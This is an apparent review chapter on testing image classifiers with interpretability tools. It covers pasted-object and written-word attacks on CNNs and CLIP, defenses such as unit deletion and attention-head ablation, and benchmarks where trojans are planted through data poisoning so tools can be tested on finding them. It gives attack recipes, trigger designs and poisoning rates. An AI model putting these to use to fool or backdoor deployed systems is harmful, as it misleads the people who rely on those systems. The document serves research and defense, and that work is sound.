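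Mu and Andreas don't give a success rate over a large set of photographs or say how many edits they tried. They did find that the network was more accurate on images where a unit with a high IoU was active (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy). Units with a low IoU, which match their formulas poorly, may therefore be better targets, but their labels are also the least reliable guide to what an attacker should paste into an image.

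### What a successful patch shows

If pasting an igloo into many different photographs of corridors changes the classifier's answer to "clean room", and pasting in unrelated objects of the same size doesn't, the classifier associates igloos with clean rooms. This is useful to know whatever the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the association runs through the labelled unit, because a pasted object changes the activations of many units at once.

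In the invented example with logits of 5.5 and 5.0, the patch might raise the other class's logit by 2.4 in total, with the labelled unit contributing only 0.8 of this. Without the unit's contribution, the logit would still be 5.0 + 1.6 = 6.6, well above 5.5. The attack succeeds, the label is accurate and the weight is large, but the classifier would have made the same mistake without the unit.

As with pixel-level attacks, one can check this by restoring the unit's original activation map and seeing whether the original answer returns. Neither Carter and colleagues nor Mu and Andreas report such a test. Mu and Andreas warn against treating explanations of units as causal proof, because such explanations can't establish a definite chain from input to decision.

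A successful attack doesn't show that the label is worded correctly. If pasting snow into an image moves the classifier's answer towards "ski resort", testing white sand and dirty snow as well would help to show whether the unit's label should be "snow" or "white ground". A failed attack is weak evidence against a label, since the pasted object may not have activated the unit.

A successful prediction is better evidence that inspecting the network revealed something if few people would have guessed it without looking inside. Few would guess that an igloo suggests a clean room, for example, whereas anyone might guess that noodles suggest a wok.

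Controls are most important when the two classes are similar, like grey whale and great white shark, snorkel and scuba diver, or frying pan and wok, which are the pairs that Carter and colleagues used. In a network with 1,000 classes, a patch that merely damages the image will rarely produce one particular unrelated answer, but damaging a photograph of a grey whale might well produce "great white shark".

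Hand-picked examples are also weak evidence unless the researcher reports the number of attempts. Suppose that adding a random object to a photograph has a 5% chance of changing the classifier's answer to a similar class. Someone who tries 50 objects then has a $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ chance of finding at least one that works.

Casper and colleagues knew of only nine earlier copy/paste attacks that had succeeded against ImageNet classifiers, and they describe these as simple proofs of concept that needed human trial and error. Three were in the paper on MILAN, the method that describes units in sentences, and each of these was developed for a single source image. The other six came from the activation atlases and from a study that used optimized patches.

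### Written words as patches

Written words can also be pasted into an image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image encoder of CLIP. They found units, which they called multimodal neurons, that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". By contrast, a person-detecting unit in GoogLeNet responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

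Goh and colleagues labeled the units by looking at generated images, dataset examples and the English words that activated each unit most when turned into images. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic.

Some of the labels can be used to design attacks. For example, a finance unit responds to both piggy banks and the characters "\$\$\$", so writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog should make the model more likely to answer "piggy bank". OpenAI reports that this works, and that photographs of handwritten text often fool the model too.

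Goh and colleagues measured the attack's success rate on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They wrote the attack text in the same font at the same eight places on every image, then classified the images with a linear classifier on top of CLIP's activations. They counted an attack as a success if the text changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. Without the text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the images.

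| Target class | Text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | \$\$\$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attack reached 97%. These rates are much more convincing than single pictures, because the position and style of the text stayed the same and the target was one specific class out of 1,000. There was no control with unrelated words, but text that only covered part of a dog would hardly produce "waste container" 95% of the time.

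It is less clear how much the unit labels contributed. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through the units, but they found "shark" and several others, including "pizza" and "rifle", by trying short class names. An attacker can write the name of the target class on an image without knowing anything about the model's units. The idea for the attacks also came partly from the model's behaviour. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing that it was learning to read and with proposing the attacks once they knew it used text to classify images.

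The unit labels suggest stranger predictions that would be a better test. For example, the unit behind "trash" responds to necklaces as well as waste containers. If adding a necklace to a photograph raised the score for "waste container", the result would be hard to explain by a general association between the two. Goh and colleagues don't report trying this.

Another part of the study tested the link between units and answers, using units for emotions. The researchers ran a blank image through the network, artificially raised the activation of one unit, and confirmed that the logit for the corresponding emotion word rose. This shows that the unit can influence the answer even when the image is blank. Adding a written word to an image and then restoring the unit's original activations would show whether the word changes the answer through the unit that suggested it.

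In the examples in *Pixels still beat text* (2021), a sticker with a word on it changes CLIP's answer to that word. A barely visible change to the pixels then makes CLIP give a third answer that matches neither the object nor the sticker. CLIP's ability to read made it vulnerable to a simpler attack, and it remained vulnerable to the older method of changing pixels.

### Removing the units that respond to text

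The MILAN paper, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, uses unit labels to repair a classifier that is easily misled by text in images. Hernandez and colleagues built a training set with 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Half of the images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner. They trained a new ResNet-18 on this set and tested it on 100 images per class, each with a randomly chosen class name in the corner.

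The network scored 58.8% on these images, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. Goh and colleagues had claimed that written-word attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. This result suggests that claim is too strong, because an ordinary classifier can become vulnerable if written words predict the class often enough in its training images.

Hernandez and colleagues then had MILAN describe 1,024 of the network's units, and 300 of the descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They ranked these 300 units by how much deleting each one reduced accuracy on normal validation images, then deleted them one at a time, least important first. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, which cut errors by 12% and recovered somewhat less than half of the accuracy lost to the text.

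A control experiment applied the same ranking to all units, regardless of their descriptions. Deleting units in that order improved accuracy by less than one point, so the labels contributed something that the ranking alone did not. This is better evidence about the units than a copy/paste attack can give, because the experiment changes the units themselves rather than the images.

The 4.9-point gain is slightly too optimistic because Hernandez and colleagues used misleading images to decide when to stop deleting units. Without such images, the gain was 3.1 points. It would also help to know how many text units MILAN finds in a similar network trained without the written class names. If it found 200 there, most of the 300 would have little to do with the problem. Most of the damage remained after the repair, so the network must have used other units for the text too, or used the same units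 for both text and objects.

### Written-word attacks in 2025 and 2026

Studies from 2025 show that models newer than the first CLIP models have the same weakness. *SCAM* (2025) introduces a set of photographs with real misleading text in the scene, along with copies that have the text removed and copies with text added digitally. Comparing a photograph with its text-free copy is a good control because little besides the text changes. Misleading text changed the answers of models that match images with text, as CLIP does, and of larger models that answer questions about images. Digital text was as effective as real text, which suggests that the artificial setup of Goh and colleagues was a reasonable substitute for handwritten labels.

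Text added to an image can mislead a model without naming the target class. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues searched for such text and for misleading logos. They reasoned that web images are full of branding and that models learn accidental correlations with it. Some combinations succeeded 100% of the time, and attacks were up to 90% effective when transferred to other models. Selecting the training data more carefully had little effect on the success rate. The search generalizes what Goh and colleagues did with dollar signs, and it doesn't require anyone to label a unit first.

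There is less evidence about the newest models, and results from 2025 may not hold for models released in 2026. Cisco has tested four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on images of text, but it measured whether they help with harmful requests written in the image. This doesn't show whether they would mistake an apple with a note on it for an iPod.

In *Dyslexify*, the defence closest to MILAN's repair, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found the attention heads that carry information about text in CLIP's vision transformers and switched them off without any retraining. Attention heads move information between the tokens of an image. The ones that carry information about text are in the second half of the network and pass it to the token that summarises the image. Switching them off improved performance on images with misleading text by up to 22%, while accuracy on a standard set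 of 100 ImageNet classes fell by less than 1%.

This gain is larger than the one from deleting 13 units in a ResNet-18, but the networks and tests are too different for a fair comparison. The loss of accuracy is small because classifying ordinary photographs rarely requires reading. A model that has to recognise a shop by its sign would probably lose much more. Logos without text may affect the answer through other heads, in which case switching off the heads that respond to text would not prevent this.

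## Searching for fooling features automatically and testing the tools on planted faults

Hand-built copy/paste attacks depend on someone noticing a clue, such as baseball stitching in a generated image or an odd word in a unit's formula. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered source-target pairs, too many to search by hand. A unit's label also stays the same whichever photograph the attacker alters, although the attack's success depends heavily on the photograph.

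For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a bee a logit of 8 for "bee" and 6 for "fly", since the two insects share wings and legs. A patch of coloured circles that lowers "bee" by 1 and raises "fly" by 2 changes the classifier's answer from "bee" to "fly". On a photograph of a bus, where the "fly" logit might be −5, the same patch would not change the answer to "fly". Feature visualization of the "fly" output may not show the circles, because wings and compound eyes raise the logit far more.

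### Patches from an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, search directly for a patch that makes a classifier mistake one class for another. They start from an image made by BigGAN, a learned generator, and adjust the values inside one of its layers. As in generator-based visualization, a small change to these values alters whole shapes rather than single pixels. In the resulting *feature-level attack*, the change to the photograph is a visible pattern that a person can describe.

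Let $\delta$ be the change to the generator's internal values and $y$ the target class. $A(x,\delta,t,l)$ is the source photograph $x$ with the patch pasted in at position $l$, after a random transformation $t$ such as blurring or rotation. The search minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[-\log p_y\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big] + L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the target. The average over photographs favours patches that work everywhere. A patch that gives the target a probability of 0.9 on one photograph and 0.01 on another has an average loss of 2.36, while one that gives 0.5 on both has a loss of only 0.69.

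Nothing in this first term stops the patch for "fly" from being a picture of a fly, which would reveal only that the classifier recognises flies. The regularizer can therefore include terms that disguise the patch. If $P$ is the patch on its own,

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 \,TV + \lambda_2 \,L_{\text{fake}}(P) + \lambda_3\, H\big(C'(P)\big) - \lambda_4 \big[-\log C'_y(P)\big].$$

$TV$ is the total variation, which penalises rough images. $L_{\text{fake}}$ is high when a network trained to detect generated images classifies the patch as generated. $H$ is the uncertainty of a classifier $C'$ about the patch, so lowering it makes the patch look like some definite class. The last term lowers the loss when $C'$ gives the target class a low probability, which discourages patches that look like the target.

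Some disguised patches still resemble their target. One patch for "pufferfish" shows a crane, and the classifier labels it a crane when it processes the patch as a full image. But the crane has a pufferfish's colouring, which may stand out more once the patch is small. Ordinary photographs of the target class still make poor patches. When shrunk to patch size, they gave the target an average probability of only 0.24%.

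The attacks work under fairly varied conditions. Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches for a ResNet-50, printed the ten most effective and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The network assigned the target class an average probability of 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some combinations worked well and others hardly at all. Some patches optimized against several other networks also fooled the ResNet-50, but many did not.

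### A traffic light on a bee

A successful patch doesn't show which part of it fools the classifier. People may notice coloured circles when the effect comes from a texture they overlook. Casper and colleagues therefore made patches without the disguise terms, inspected them by eye, and turned their descriptions into copy/paste attacks, which contain only natural objects.

Patches that made the ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, whereas a patch optimized pixel by pixel for the same purpose contained no coherent objects. The circles suggested a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's classification changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

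This prediction is striking because few people would connect traffic lights with flies. However, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches for each such attack and displayed only the six of 50 source photographs on which the target's probability rose most, so a patch that worked on just 12% of the photographs could fill the display. They also didn't test unrelated objects of the same size.

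*Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) makes descriptions easier to test by restricting the search to black curves that a person can draw. The algorithm adjusts the curves until the classifier gives a wrong answer, then shrinks them as long as the attack still works under small shifts and rotations. For example, three small circles drawn on a photograph of a helicopter made a ResNet-50 classify it as an airplane. People who drew three circles on other helicopter photographs also fooled the network. This supports the description better than copying the original doodle would, because the new drawings share little with the original except what the description mentions.

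### Indian and African elephants

Casper and colleagues also compared their patches with feature visualization. The patches that made the classifier label Indian elephants as African suggested that a blue object would cause the same mistake, and pasting one in did. They then used ordinary feature visualization to generate six images for each of the two class outputs. The images for African elephants had no more blue than those for Indian elephants, and the researchers found nothing else in them that suggested a useful patch.

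Their explanation is that the two classes share most of their features. Visualizing "African elephant" mainly produces elephants, but the attacker needs to know what to add to an image that already contains one. This is plausible and fits the invented bee example. However, the result is weak evidence about the methods in general, because it covers only one pair of classes, and the people who judged the images had devised the competing method and already knew about the blue objects. For bees and flies, the same comparison did find limited signs of features resembling traffic lights.

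The comparison also used a simple form of visualization. The activation atlases compare two classes directly, which is closer to what an attacker needs than two separate sets of images.

### SNAFUE: from synthetic patches to photographs

In their 2022 paper on automated copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues removed the person from the search. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), looks for photographs that the classifier represents in the same way as successful synthetic patches. For one source class and one target class, it works as follows:

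1. Train 30 feature-level patches and keep the ten that fool the classifier best.
2. Run these and 265,457 natural images through the classifier, and record each image's activations in the layer just before the logits.
3. Give less weight to units whose activation varies a lot across the ten synthetic patches.
4. Find the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch, after removing images that resemble the target class.
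5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and return the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The weight in step 3 is $1 - \sigma/\mu$, or zero if that is negative, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activation across the synthetic patches. A unit with activations of 4, 5 and 6 on three patches has $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, so its weight is 0.8. A unit with activations of 0, 0 and 9 gets a weight of zero. Only one patch activates it, so the attack evidently works without it.

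The method also multiplies each synthetic patch's activations by a measure of the patch's success. As described, this has almost no effect, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. It only removes the least successful patch, whose multiplier is zero.

SNAFUE can search such a large collection because it computes the natural images' activations once and reuses them for every pair of classes. Pasting all 265,457 images into source photographs would take far longer. Most of the computing time goes into training the synthetic patches, and using as few as four of them worked about as well as 64.

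### What the automated search found

The researchers first tried to reproduce the nine earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches resembled the objects that people had found. The ten patches for turning bees into flies worked 25% of the time on average, and those for grey whales and great white sharks worked 33% of the time. The rate for bees is probably a better guide to how often such attacks work than the single 97% example, although this test used a different network, a ResNet-18.

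They then attacked each of the 1,000 classes with its five most easily confused classes as targets, and kept ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs. The best patch fooled the classifier at least half the time for 963 pairs, or 19%. Many of the patches for a pair had an obvious theme:

| Source class | Natural patches | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Cats | Carton |
| Bicycle built for two | Young children | Tricycle |
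| Great white shark | Black and white birds | Killer whale |
| Frying pan | Parallel lines | Spatula |
| Rock crab | Red and orange cars | Fiddler crab |

Casper and colleagues see two kinds of fault here. The first is a bias learned from the training photographs, in which children probably appear with tricycles, and cats with cartons. The second is a failure to separate things with similar colouring. This is the more likely fault with black and white birds and killer whales, which don't appear together, and with the baseball and the shark.

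The method appears to choose the best patches using the same 50 photographs on which it reports their success, which would inflate the 19% figure. The control patches cut from photographs of the target class went through the same screening, so they are a fairer comparison, and they did better overall than SNAFUE's patches. The researchers also report that in all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. This is a lenient test, because trying ten patches on 50 photographs gives each pair 500 attempts.

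Dissimilar classes were much harder to confuse. The researchers tried to make the classifier label ten classes of clothing, which stand in for pedestrians, as ten classes of traffic-related objects. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. In the most successful attack, which made the classifier label suits as traffic lights, both kinds of patch had orange circles. The synthetic ones worked 99% of the time and the natural ones 23%. Either the generator exaggerates the circles beyond anything in a photograph, or the synthetic patches also contain patterns that people don't notice, in which case "orange circles" describes only part of what fools the classifier.

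SNAFUE also leaves the interpretation to a person, and the ten images don't always have a clear theme. For one pair of dog breeds, several of the images had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, so it was unclear which of these mattered. A captioning model combined with ChatGPT 3.5 missed similar details. It described the black and white birds only as birds, leaving out the colours that probably make the attack work.

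### Trojans with known triggers

Researchers who find a strange association in an ordinary classifier don't know how many others they missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the faults themselves. Each fault was a *trojan*, which makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer when a chosen trigger appears in the image. They then tested whether people could identify the triggers from the images that various tools produced.

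They planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of ImageNet's training images and training for two more passes over the data:

| Type | Example of a trigger and its answer | Change to the training images | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | Paste the patch into 1 in 3,000 and change the label | 92–98% |
| Style | A jaguar-fur style gives "vizsla" | Redraw 1 in 3,000 in the style and change the label | 82–100% |
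| Natural feature | A fork gives "cicada" | Relabel about 1 in 1,500 that already contain the object | 31–43% |

There were four trojans of each type. Two of the patches and two of the styles worked only on images from one source class. For example, a green star made the network classify wallets as orangutans but had no such effect on other classes. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points, a drop that a user without the original network would be unlikely to notice.

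The researchers compared nine tools. Each generated or selected 100 images per trojan and kept the ten with the best loss. Participants saw these ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so the chance level was 12.5%. There were ten surveys, one per tool and one that combined them all, with 100 different people assigned to each. The averages for each type in this table come from the published results for the twelve trojans:

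| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, an earlier trojan detector | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, Fourier, class output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
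| Patch optimized pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level patch, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

(A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The search adjusts this network instead of the image.)

Feature-level patches were the best single tool, but 47% is not high for a test with eight options. Corrected for guessing, as in the two-photograph tests, this score means participants knew the answer to only $(8 \times 0.47 - 1)/7 \approx 39\%$ of the questions. In practice nobody would supply a list that includes the right answer, so finding a real fault would be harder.

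### How feature visualization did

The Fourier method had helped people in the two-photograph tests, but here they scored at chance level with it. The CPPN version did far better on class outputs, and 97% of participants identified the smiley emoji from its images. The results don't rule out feature visualization, but they show that its success depends heavily on how the search represents the image. Some of the inner-unit runs with the off-the-shelf code failed and produced grey images, which may have lowered the scores in those rows.

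Visualizing inner units was no better than visualizing the class output, and with CPPNs it was clearly worse. This result is relevant to whether labels of single units help people find faults. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together represent a trigger, and that images for ten different units contain many distracting features.

The way they chose the units may be another reason. They doubled each unit's activation on validation images and picked the ten units that raised the target's logit most. Doubling zero changes nothing, so this method misses a unit that responds strongly only to a green star and is at zero on almost all of these images. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of using inner units than against inner units in general. The study didn't test network dissection or any other method that labels units with words.

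The benchmark also gives a small test of the argument from the elephants. For the trojans limited to one source class, the feature-level methods and SNAFUE had access to photographs of that class, and feature visualization did not. For the green star, 73% of people recognised the trigger from CPPN feature visualizations of the class output, compared with 37% from feature-level patches and 4% from SNAFUE. For a strawberry patch that made the network classify red wolves as geese, the figures were 1% for the CPPN images, 10% for feature-level patches and 9% for SNAFUE. Knowing the source class didn't give a consistent advantage on these two patches.

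### How far to trust the ranking

With 100 people per survey, the standard error for one tool on one trojan is at most five percentage points. Results differ much more between trojans. With feature-level patches from the retrained generator, 1% of people recognised the fork and 100% recognised the sandwich. So tools whose averages are ten points apart could easily rank differently on another set of twelve trojans. The combined survey's lead over the best single tool, 49% against 47%, is not statistically significant.

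The results also depend on the choice of triggers. Tools with a learned generator did best on natural objects, perhaps because the generator has learned to draw similar things, while the CPPN version did best on patches such as the emoji. The benchmark's creators had devised three of the nine tools, including the top two, so results from other groups are especially valuable.

None of the tools made style trojans reliably recognisable. TABOR had the highest average for them, but its images looked like noise. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others, so a multiple-choice test can make a failed visualization look slightly successful.

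Trojans may also be easier to find than real faults, because this kind of training tends to produce an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. A tool that fails to find trojans would probably also have trouble finding accidental faults of the same kind, but a tool that succeeds might still miss them.

The same study tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the patch triggers. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, consistently located the trigger better than a plain edge detector. So saliency maps would have been a poor substitute for generated images, even for someone who already had photographs of the trigger.

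### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, opened the benchmark to other groups. Entrants had to beat the 49% record, which the combination of all nine tools had set, and could also try to identify four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network. For these there was no list of options, and any method was allowed. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report these guesses:

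| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

RFLA-Gen2, by Yun and colleagues, also set the new record with crowd workers. It retrains an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier and selects the most effective. FEUD first optimizes a patch, then describes it with CLIP and uses the description to redraw it more realistically. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation last of the four new methods.

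Prototype Generation is the closest of these to ordinary feature visualization. It starts from noise and optimizes an image to maximize a class output, with weak penalties and a diversity term. Its creators found that maximizing the logit tended to hide the trojans behind the class's normal features. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the problem remained. This supports the explanation for the elephants, that the strongest evidence for a class can hide a weaker association that matters more to an attacker.

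TextCAVs produces words instead of images. It learns a linear map from CLIP's representation of a word to the classifier's activation space, which gives each concept $c$ a direction $v_c$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

$$S_k(c) = v_c \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h},$$

where $h$ is the layer's activations. Many concepts affect a class for good reasons, so the method ranks them by how much higher $S_k(c)$ is in the trojaned network than in a normal ImageNet network. If the class "drum" is sensitive to "drumstick" in both networks but to "carrot" only in the trojaned one, "carrot" moves to the top of the list.

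That comparison is powerful, but it requires a clean network. RFLA-Gen2 also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one, so both entries that found all four secret triggers had this advantage. Having a clean network is realistic when someone has tampered with a public model and the original is still available. A fault that came from the original training data would be in both networks, so comparing them could fail to reveal it.

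Casper and colleagues conclude that existing tools can help people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but that style triggers are still hard to find. They can't tell whether the tools fail to reconstruct the styles or crowd workers fail to recognise them.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Twelve trojans in one network are a narrow basis for comparing tools. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* introduces 130 vision models, each with a known dependence on some visual attribute. The dependences fall into 18 categories, and the researchers control their type and strength. They can therefore measure how strong a fault has to be before a tool finds it, which they couldn't do with the trojan benchmark because nearly all its triggers of a given type have the same strength. The researchers use the models to test SAIA, the agent that writes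 and runs its own experiments, so the results measure automated detection rather than how well people understand a tool's output.

The trojan benchmark compares tools with random guessing, not with what someone could discover by trying out images on the classifier. *Pando* (2026) includes such a comparison, though for language models. It trains a known decision rule into each model and gives every investigator the same ten examples of the model's inputs and answers. Some investigators also receive the output of an interpretability tool. All of them must then predict the model's answers to new inputs, so any gain in accuracy over investigators who had only the examples measures what the tool contributed. A version for image classifiers could let one group query a trojaned network freely and give another group the same access plus feature visualizations.
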